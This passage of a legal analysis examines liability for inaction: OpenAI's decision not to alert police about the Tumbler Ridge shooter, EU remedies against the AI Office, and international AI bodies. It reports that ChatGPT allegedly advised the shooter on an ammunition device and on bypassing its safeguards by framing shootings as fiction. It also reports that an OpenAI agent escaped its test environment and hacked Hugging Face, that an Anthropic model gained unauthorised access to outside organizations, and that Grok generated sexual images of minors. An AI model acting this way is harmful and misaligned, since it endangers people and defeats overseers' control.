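OpenAI is a company, not an international organization, and has no treaty mandate. But it had to decide whether to pass on a warning, much as UN headquarters had to with Dallaire's cable, so the same five questions about duty, knowledge, capacity, effect and forum apply. The question of forum is easier because a company has no immunity from the courts.

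### What OpenAI has acknowledged

OpenAI explained its actions in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February 2026. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered banning it and referring it to the police. They banned it but did not see "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral.

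The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but the company discovered this account only after the attack, when her name became public.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). About two dozen other people were injured.

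In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). OpenAI is still fighting the claims in court.

### What the plaintiffs allege

Seven families sued OpenAI in a California federal court on 29 April. They alleged that ChatGPT's design is inherently dangerous and that OpenAI chose not to warn the police (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*). On 2 September, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed another 30 complaints.

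The most serious allegation is in the new complaints and concerns who made the decision. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI's investigators concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The plaintiffs allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, then overruled the investigators, and that Altman approved. They make part of this claim "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but do not assert direct knowledge.

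Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision. He said the investigators report to him and denied that public relations played any role.

A weaker version of the allegation has some support. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police. That would show disagreement among the staff, but not that the safety team had made a formal recommendation or that executives rejected one to protect the company's image.

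The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of causing harm through its product. According to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. ChatGPT also reportedly told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction. If these reports are right, the case involves both an act and a failure to act, as the Haitian cholera claims did. The plaintiffs could then argue that OpenAI supplied a dangerous product, a claim that does not depend on a duty to warn. Courts are still working out how product liability applies to a chatbot's answers.

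### Where the lawsuits stand

The province announced its own suit in July and said on 21 September that it had filed it in California. In the filing, the province makes the same claim about overruled reviewers and argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Weichel's *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Eby had earlier blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

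OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. In its motions, reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), the company argues that the shooting involves local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and that the witnesses and records are in the province. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, replied that OpenAI made its decision in the United States.

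The Indian villagers who sued the International Finance Corporation lost a similar argument because the judges found that the central conduct took place at the power plant in India. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs seem to have a stronger argument, since they can point to a particular decision by particular employees. Even if they lose on this point, they could presumably sue again in a Canadian court, an option nobody had against the UN.

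On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret. The company had declined to give them to the province. Corley ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, which the parties must discuss separately. She did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent. The logs should show what OpenAI's reviewers could have read in June 2025, but not their discussions of it.

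### The duty to warn

Under the common law, people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. The best-known exception comes from California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a woman whom the psychologist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and two months later Poddar killed her.

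In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists' special relationship with their patients gives them a duty to protect others. If they conclude, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient is a serious danger to someone, they must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California later limited their liability by statute to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable victim". Therapists can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police about the threat.

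Both sides can find some support in this rule. OpenAI's staff read a troubled young user's private conversations to judge whether she was dangerous, which put OpenAI much closer to a therapist's position than most companies are. But OpenAI was not treating her, could not examine her, and has hundreds of millions of users. The analogy is weak for ordinary users, though it becomes much stronger once trained staff have singled out one account and considered calling the police.

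The outcome may then depend on whether Van Rootselaar identified any victims. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. OpenAI could rely on that ruling if she never mentioned the school. The plaintiffs could reply that OpenAI did not need to know the victims' names to call the police.

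OpenAI has already argued, in a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, that it had no duty to warn and could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Canadian law might not help the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs much. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a clear, serious and imminent danger can override lawyer-client confidentiality. The ruling allows a warning, but the court did not settle whether anyone must give one.

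OpenAI's own promises are another possible basis for liability. In American law, someone who undertakes to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly, for example if people relied on that protection. OpenAI monitored conversations and had a procedure for telling the police, and the province says it "proudly represented that ChatGPT was safe". But it is doubtful that anyone in Tumbler Ridge relied on OpenAI's monitoring in the way that the people of Srebrenica relied on the UN.

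### The threshold and the missed call

In June 2025 OpenAI's policy, as Edelson quotes it, required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before the company would tell the police. The attack was eight months away, so the reviewers may well have applied the rule correctly, in which case the problem was the rule. The International Court of Justice required Serbia to act once it should have known of a serious risk of genocide. A court could similarly ask whether OpenAI's threshold was reasonable instead of accepting it.

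OpenAI seems to have concluded that it had been too strict about when to report accounts. O'Leary wrote that under its revised criteria the company would now report the same account. That is a striking concession, although American rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using later precautions to prove earlier negligence. She also wrote that OpenAI had been changing its criteria for several months, so the changes apparently began before the attack. If OpenAI had rechecked old bans against the new criteria, it might have reported the account in time.

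OpenAI clearly could have made that call, but its effect is harder to judge. Canadian police can ask a judge for a warrant to seize guns from someone who appears dangerous, but the RCMP would have had to find the conversations convincing, and Van Rootselaar would have had months to get other weapons. Courts in California and Canada generally require proof that the defendant could probably have prevented the harm, rather than awarding damages for a lost chance as the Dutch courts did. The province's claim that a call "could" have prevented the attack would therefore not be enough by itself.

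### Reporting harmless users

A developer can also wrong people by reporting them. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest of a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

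His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Experts cited in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also stressed the need to examine the whole conversation. When OpenAI decided to refer him, it could not have been sure whether the referral would save a child's life or jail a man for something he would never have done.

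An example with invented figures shows the difficulty. Suppose a company flags 1,000 users for violent conversations, and two of them are planning an attack.

| Rule for telling the police | Attackers reported | Harmless users reported | Attackers missed | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged user | 2 | 998 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Serious risk | 2 | 98 | 0 | 2% |
| Credible and imminent risk | 1 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
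| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 2 | – |

Reporting everyone sends the police to 998 people who planned nothing. If reviewers can pick out the serious risks, reporting only those spares 900 of these people without missing an attacker. Also requiring the risk to be imminent spares another 89 but leaves one attacker unreported.

The looser "serious risk" rule is better if missing an attacker is more than 89 times as bad as reporting a harmless user. If the police would stop only one in four of the attackers reported to them, that threshold rises to 356 times. Many people would accept this number of false reports to prevent a school shooting if each one led to a short conversation with an officer, but they might not if each led to an armed raid or 54 days in a cell.

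The lawsuits push companies towards reporting too much. In the earlier penalty calculation for preventive war, a state that faced no penalty for wrongly refusing to act never acted. Companies have the opposite imbalance, because one that stays silent may face dozens of lawsuits, while a harmless user may never learn who reported them. If needless reports carried no penalty, a company that cared only about penalties would report everyone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lets users appeal against bans and other enforcement decisions, but it describes no separate procedure for challenging a referral to the police.

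### What changed afterwards

OpenAI no longer waits for a user to state the target, means and timing of an attack before it tells the police. Mental-health and behavioural experts help it with difficult cases. The company also promised Canada that it would give Canadian police a direct contact and get better at detecting banned users who return.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced further limits, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, give teenagers fewer practical details about weapons, and be able to end chats in which someone fixates on hurting others.

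OpenAI also disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo points out that the company gave no earlier figure and did not say how many referrals led to charges. If only one in ten were right, as under the "imminent" rule above, 180 of 200 would concern harmless people. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing error rates. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the new threshold is better than the old one.

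Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives within weeks of the attack. According to headlines in The Logic, the federal government also reconvened an expert panel on online harms and threatened legislation unless the company changed its practices. Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, favours a legal framework for reporting serious online threats. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist is more wary of such reporting, as the title of his *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) shows. Transparency would not have alerted the RCMP in this case, but unlike a duty to report alone, it would let outsiders check for both failures to act and wrong actions.

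### Whether incident-reporting laws would have applied

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining safety systems are those who profit from them. Some governments have begun to require AI developers to report incidents, but these laws deal mainly with dangers from the models themselves.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

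The law defines such incidents so narrowly that one person planning a shooting with ordinary guns would not qualify. They include injuries caused by losing control of a model and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, through means such as expert help with biological weapons or a model committing crimes without meaningful human oversight.

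New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its amended text largely follows California's definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report, and the act would not have covered this case either.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act comes closer. Since August 2025 it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. An incident or malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to a single death can count. OpenAI might have had to report the shooting if ChatGPT's answers contributed to it, though it is unclear whether deaths in Canada are covered. But the duty would have arisen only after people had died, and the report would have gone to Brussels, so the RCMP would have learned nothing from it in June 2025.

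Another European law fits the decision OpenAI faced that month better. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety is likely, even if the danger is not imminent. But the article was written for services that store users' content, so it is uncertain whether it covers a chatbot. It also provides for reports to European authorities, not Canadian ones.

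## The European Commission as AI regulator and the court action for failure to act

The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), receives AI developers' incident reports and decides whether to investigate. If it does nothing, EU law offers a court action for failure to act, a remedy that the people harmed in Rwanda, Haiti and West Africa never had. But this action covers few of the AI Office's tasks.

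### How the action works

The rules are in Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's founding treaties. In the text published by the European Union (2012), a claimant must show that an EU institution or agency failed to act "in infringement of the Treaties". There are three steps:

1. The claimant formally calls on the institution to act.
2. The institution has two months to define its position.
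3. If it does not, the claimant has another two months to sue.

Member states and EU institutions such as the Parliament can sue over a failure to act even if it did not harm them. A person or company can sue only over an institution's failure to address a binding act to them. The courts have relaxed this rule slightly. In a state-aid case in the legal database Lexploria, a company could sue over the Commission's inaction on aid to a competitor. A person with no more at stake than the general public still cannot sue.

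The institution can usually end a private claimant's case just by replying. In *Pesqueras Echebastar SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a reply defeats the action even after the two-month deadline, as long as it comes before the lawsuit. If the failure ends after the lawsuit has begun, the case loses its purpose and the judges do not rule on it, as the Court of First Instance's *Ladbroke Racing Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (1994) shows. The reply does not have to give claimants what they wanted. They can try to have a refusal annulled, but only if they could have challenged the act they requested.

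Even the Court of Justice has faced an action for failure to act. In *CJ v Court of Justice of the European Union* (2020), someone asked the Court to remove their name from old case documents online, and the Court took a position only after they sued.

One EU institution can sue another for failure to act even after the other has refused to act. In *Parliament v Commission* (2023), the European Court of Justice reasoned that if a refusal blocked such an action, the Commission could go on failing to act simply by explaining why it would not.

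### The criteria that were due in 2013

A 2012 EU regulation on biocides, such as disinfectants and insect repellents, in principle bars active substances that interfere with the body's hormones. It required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria for identifying these substances, with a deadline of 13 December 2013.

The Commission missed the deadline. Sweden had already raised concerns in October 2013, and the Commission replied in February 2014 that it planned an impact assessment and a public consultation. Sweden then formally called on the Commission to act. In May the Commission answered that the work was continuing, according to *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016), a note by the Council of the European Union's lawyers. Sweden sued in July, and four other member states, the Parliament and the Council supported it.

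The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, held that the letter of May 2014 had not defined the Commission's position, so the case could proceed. In December 2015 it ruled that the Commission had breached a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation" (*Judgment in Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission*, 2015).

The Commission had argued that critics considered its draft criteria unscientific and bad for trade within the EU. The judges found this irrelevant, because the legislators had already balanced trade against health and had kept the deadline. The regulation did not require an impact assessment, and even if it had, that would not have excused the delay. Roger (2017), in a commentary on the case, concludes that strong private opposition does not justify weakening protection that the legislators have chosen.

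The case was easy because the Commission's duty had a deadline. The judges did not have to decide what the Commission knew, or whether earlier criteria would have prevented anyone from falling ill. The second is the kind of counterfactual question that cost the Srebrenica families most of their damages.

The remedy was weak because the court could only declare that the Commission had failed to act. The Commission then had to take the necessary measures, but it faced no new deadline or fine. The campaign group Health Care Without Harm Europe complained in *European Commission 'Breached Law' on EDCs Criteria Definition Delay* that the impact assessment would delay the criteria until 2017. The Commission adopted them in September 2017, more than 20 months after the judgment and almost four years late.

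### When the Commission may choose

A deadline and the word "shall" do not always oblige the Commission to act. *Parliament v Commission* concerned a regulation under which the Commission "shall adopt" a measure suspending visa-free travel for citizens of any country that still requires visas from some EU citizens after 24 months. The United States still required visas from Bulgarians, Croatians, Cypriots and Romanians. The Commission refused to suspend visa-free travel for Americans because it thought this would be counterproductive.

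The European Court of Justice accepted that the wording seemed to leave the Commission no choice. But another clause required the Commission to consider the effect on foreign relations, which would have been pointless if suspension were automatic. The judges concluded that the Commission had discretion and had stayed within it, and the Parliament lost. A claimant therefore has to read the whole law to find out whether a duty is unconditional.

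Enforcement is usually discretionary. The Commission can take a member state to court for breaking EU law, but nobody can make it do so. A ruling in the BAILII database holds that a private person cannot use the action for failure to act to force the Commission to sue, because the treaty lets it choose. The rule is sensible because no regulator can pursue every breach, and a judge who sees only one complaint cannot easily decide which matter most. But it also protects a regulator that ignores a serious danger.

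Competition law offers a compromise. The Commission does not have to investigate every complaint about a cartel, but it must examine each one carefully and give reasons if it rejects it. The complainant can then challenge those reasons in court. The AI Act does not clearly give complainants the same right.

### Damages for an omission

People whom the EU has harmed can also claim compensation under Article 340 of the same treaty. The EU's own courts hear these claims, so the immunity that defeated the cholera victims does not arise. In *Hamoudi v Frontex* (2025), the European Court of Justice restates the conditions:

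- The institution committed a "sufficiently serious breach" of a rule intended to give rights to individuals.
- The claimant suffered real and certain damage.
- The breach directly caused the damage.

An omission can support a claim only if the law required the institution to act. If the institution had wide discretion, the claimant must show that it manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of that discretion, but if it had little or none, an ordinary breach can be enough. A claim is therefore more likely to succeed over a missed deadline than over a slow investigation.

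A claimant would also struggle to show that the rule protects individuals. In *Peter Paul* (2004), depositors blamed poor supervision for the money they lost when a German bank failed. The European Court of Justice held that the EU's rules on banking supervision gave them no right to have the supervisors act. The Commission would surely cite this case if someone injured by an AI model sued it for failing to regulate the developer.

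Claims about wrongful intervention are also hard to win. The parcel company UPS sought about 1.7 billion euros in compensation after judges annulled the Commission's ban on its merger with a rival. It lost in 2023, mainly because it could not prove that the Commission's errors had caused its losses.

### The Frontex appeals

Two recent cases have made it easier to sue an EU body over something it failed to stop. Both concern Frontex, the EU's border agency, which supports national border guards.

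Alaa Hamoudi, a Syrian, says he landed on the Greek island of Samos in April 2020 with 21 other people, hoping to claim asylum. He says police took their phones and forced them back out to sea, while a Frontex surveillance plane flew over several times. The General Court did not order Frontex to produce its records, and it dismissed his claim for damages because he could not prove conclusively that he had been there.

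On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice set that decision aside. According to the European Court of Justice's *Action for damages brought against Frontex in a case of pushback* (2025), requiring conclusive proof from people in Hamoudi's position could give Frontex "de facto immunity". He needed only prima facie evidence, meaning an account detailed and consistent enough to call for an answer. His own statement and a press article were sufficient. The General Court must now investigate, using information Frontex holds.

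The second case, the European Court of Justice's *Joint return operations* (2025), concerned a Syrian couple and their four children whom Greece and Frontex transferred to Turkey in 2016, days after the family said they wanted asylum. The General Court had found no causal link between Frontex's conduct and the harm, since only Greece could decide on asylum and returns. The Court of Justice held that Greece's power to decide did not excuse Frontex from its duty to check that a written return decision existed for every passenger.

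Neither ruling awarded compensation. Both cases went back to the General Court, which does not appear to have decided them yet. The claimants still have to prove a sufficiently serious breach, and the family must also show that a check would have kept them in Greece.

The *Hamoudi* ruling matters for other regulators. Frontex had argued that nobody had told it of the incident, and the European Court of Justice held that an agency with a duty to monitor such operations could not simply plead ignorance. A claimant might use the court's reasoning to get files from the AI Office. But the judges relied heavily on the migrants' vulnerability and Frontex's presence in the area, so a software company would get less sympathy.

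### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had formal powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Office's powers escalate. It can demand documents, then evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. Finally, it can require the company to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The limits for refusing information or access are 1 per cent or 7.5 million euros.

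A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which gives the Office one of the grounds for an evaluation. An alert does not oblige the Office to act, though it should be hard to ignore.

The Office has few staff for this work. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that its resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

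The Commission still took its first formal step quickly. It sent providers requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed this was the first use of the new powers.

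Later requests concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, and that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

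Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead on AI, said that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic informed EU officials. Both may be right, since a company can notify the Commission without telling the Parliament. This matters because a regulator's responsibility for inaction depends on when it knew.

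On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). So far the Office seems to have only asked questions, which is a reasonable way to begin, but an open letter that Uuk describes urged it to move on to evaluations, withdrawals and fines where necessary.

### Duties and choices

The case law makes it fairly easy to predict which of the Office's failures a court could examine.

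| Task under the AI Act | Fixed date | What happened | Could a court find a failure to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Still a draft at the end of July | Yes, probably |
| Have a code of practice for general-purpose models ready | 2 May 2025 | Published on 10 July 2025 | Yes, until it appeared |
| Demand documents from a provider | None | First done on 24 August 2026 | Very unlikely |
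| Evaluate a model | None | At the Office's discretion | Very unlikely |
| Restrict or withdraw a model, or fine its provider | None | At the Commission's discretion | Very unlikely |

The high-risk guidelines resemble the chemical criteria. They were meant to help companies work out whether the Act's strictest rules for AI systems, such as those used in hiring, apply to them. The Commission missed the deadline, and *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, its announcement at the end of July, still listed only draft guidelines.

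A member state could have called on the Commission in February to publish the guidelines and then sued in April. Sweden waited 17 months for its judgment, although the court gave its case priority. At that pace, a ruling would have come in September 2027, and the Commission could have ended the case at any time before then by publishing the guidelines. Companies waiting for the guidelines could not have sued, because guidelines are not binding and are not addressed to anyone in particular.

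The delay probably did limited harm, since the EU has postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027. A failure to investigate a dangerous model could do far more harm, but the Office has discretion over investigations, so the action for failure to act works best against delays in paperwork.

This also affects the Office's incentives, because a company can challenge a fine in court, where judges may cancel or reduce it, but hardly anyone can challenge a decision not to investigate. In the penalty calculation used earlier for preventive war, the Office therefore faces a real penalty for acting wrongly and almost none for wrongly refusing to act. Fear of public blame may still push it to act, especially after a well-publicized incident.

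### A warning that nobody answers

Suppose a researcher finds that a widely used general-purpose model reliably helps with attacks on hospital networks, and that its developer has known this for months. The researcher warns the AI Office and hears nothing.

PPC Land describes the Office's three channels for such reports. The general complaint tool covers AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot whose provider also made the underlying model, but it excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model providers. Only "downstream" companies, which build products on someone else's model, can file a formal complaint about the model rules. A third channel lets people who work with AI providers report violations anonymously. An outside researcher with a warning about the model itself can use none of these channels and has to write an ordinary letter.

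| Who gives the warning | How | What they can do about silence |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Letter | Complain to the European Ombudsman; a lawsuit would probably be inadmissible |
| Downstream company | Formal complaint in its own name | Call on the Commission to act, then perhaps sue for an answer |
| Employee of the developer | Anonymous whistleblower tool | Follow up through a secure inbox; suing would reveal who they are |
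| Scientific panel | Qualified alert | Repeat the alert |
| Member state or the European Parliament | Formal call to act | Sue even after a refusal, but probably lose because the power is discretionary |

The researcher's best hope is to persuade one of the others. A downstream company has the strongest individual claim because the Act expressly lets it complain. Suppose it complains on 1 March and formally calls on the Commission to act on 1 May. If it has no reply by 1 July, it has until 1 September to sue for failure to act. If the Commission writes on 20 August that it will not investigate, and the company has not yet sued, it can no longer bring that action. A reply in October would end a lawsuit already under way. A letter saying only that work is continuing might not be enough, as the Commission found in the Swedish case.

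The company could therefore realistically hope to win an answer but not an investigation. Even a written refusal would have some value, because it would show that the Office knew of the hazard and why it did nothing. The company also takes a risk, because it depends on the developer it is accusing, and the developer can get access to the file.

If someone then attacks a hospital with the model's help, injured patients could claim damages under Article 340. The letter would help prove that the Office knew. But the patients would have to overcome the *Peter Paul* ruling and show that the Office's inaction was a manifest and grave misuse of discretion. They would also have to prove that an investigation would have led to a fix in time. A claim against the developer would almost certainly be easier.

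### The Grok inquiry

An investigation that the Commission opened in January 2026 shows how it can respond to a warning. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. This produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). On 7 January, *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported that Grok was still making sexualised images of well-known women and of minors.

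On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It was examining whether X had assessed and reduced the risks before it added Grok's functions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened formal investigation into X’s compliance with obligations*. The AI Office could not yet use its powers under the AI Act.

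xAI, the company that developed Grok, announced technical restrictions that month. They did not solve the problem. In June the magazine Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's website, as Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) relates. On 3 December, 311 days after the investigation began, Vergnolle was still describing it as a test of whether the EU can enforce its rules.

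The Commission opened the investigation fairly quickly but has been slow to reach a result, though this pace is not unusual by its own standards. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced preliminary findings on scam advertisements only 31 months later. Companies need time to defend themselves, and a rushed decision may not survive in court. But the women and children in these pictures cannot wait years for help. An action for failure to act would have little chance, because the Digital Services Act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation.

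The law has since improved for people in their position. A ban on AI tools that make such images took effect on 2 December 2026, and the AI Office now supervises AI systems built into very large platforms like X. Someone whom Grok is used to undress in an image on X can therefore use the general complaint tool, unlike the researcher in the example above, but still has no right to a decision.

### What the Ombudsman can add

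The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU bodies, including unexplained delays and unanswered letters. Any EU citizen or resident can complain without being personally affected, so this is the most open route for the researcher. But the Ombudsman cannot order the Commission to do anything, and a complaint does not suspend the deadline for going to court.

A case about X shows what the European Ombudsman can achieve. In 2024 someone requested X's report assessing its own platform's risks, and the Commission refused to release it. In November 2025 the Ombudswoman recommended that the Commission assess the report for release, aiming for the widest possible public access. The Commission did not follow her recommendation, and in May 2026, almost 20 months after the complaint, she confirmed her finding of maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman regrets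 Commission’s handling of access request for X’s assessment* (2026).

The complainant did not get the report, but the inquiry made the Commission defend its secrecy publicly. The Commission had argued, among other things, that it could not itself judge whether the report contained commercial secrets. Access to such documents is important for judging inaction because they could show what a regulator knew before a scandal.

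The Ombudswoman has also examined the Commission's work on AI. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code of practice for general-purpose models seemed to excuse some providers from a duty in the Act to keep records of energy use. The Commission had replied that it could only approve or reject the code as a whole. In *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Ombudswoman asked it to explain that position and set a date for a first meeting. She could similarly ask the AI Office why it had ignored a warning, though she would probably not challenge a reasoned decision to take no action on a model.

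### The American comparison

American courts make much the same distinction between duties and choices. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, they can compel a federal agency to take action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this power to specific actions that the law requires. An action that is overdue under a statutory deadline usually qualifies. Unlike the EU's judges, an American court can order the agency to act and set a new deadline.

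Courts mostly cannot review decisions not to enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the US Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had not approved for that purpose, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals, since an agency has to decide how to use limited resources. A claimant can overcome the presumption if Congress has told the agency when it must enforce.

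People who ask a US agency for a new rule have a better chance in court. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Environmental Protection Agency had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Supreme Court reviewed the refusal and told the agency to base its reasons on the statute. A refusal can therefore be challenged in court in the United States, whereas in the EU it often ends an action for failure to act.

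Damages again depend on whether officials had discretion. The federal government is immune from claims about officials' policy choices, but not from claims that they ignored a specific instruction. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from a vaccine. The Supreme Court let the family pursue its claim that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving the required test data. Like Frontex with its passengers, the officials allegedly skipped a check that the law gave them no discretion to skip.

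## What an international AI regulator could be made to answer for

No international body has powers over AI developers comparable to the European Commission's. Several have started work on AI since 2024, but they study the technology, discuss it or compare ways of testing it, and none can order a company to stop.

### The bodies that exist in late 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly conference. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 experts who summarize existing research. They publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need, and they may not deal with military AI.

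The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a conference that lasts up to two days a year. The first, held in Geneva in July 2026, called for an inclusive system of global governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The second is due in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that governments still disagree about the "institutional forms" AI governance should take.

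National testing bodies have their own network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, and completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network shares methods but has no authority over developers. Galdon Clavell and Magaard complain in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (2026) that the institutes have no mandate to monitor systems already in use.

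Some governments are building other channels. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It will be an international organization in the full legal sense, so the 2011 Articles on responsibility should in principle apply to it. But its announced aim is to promote cooperation, which is hard to turn into a duty to respond to any particular danger. In September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

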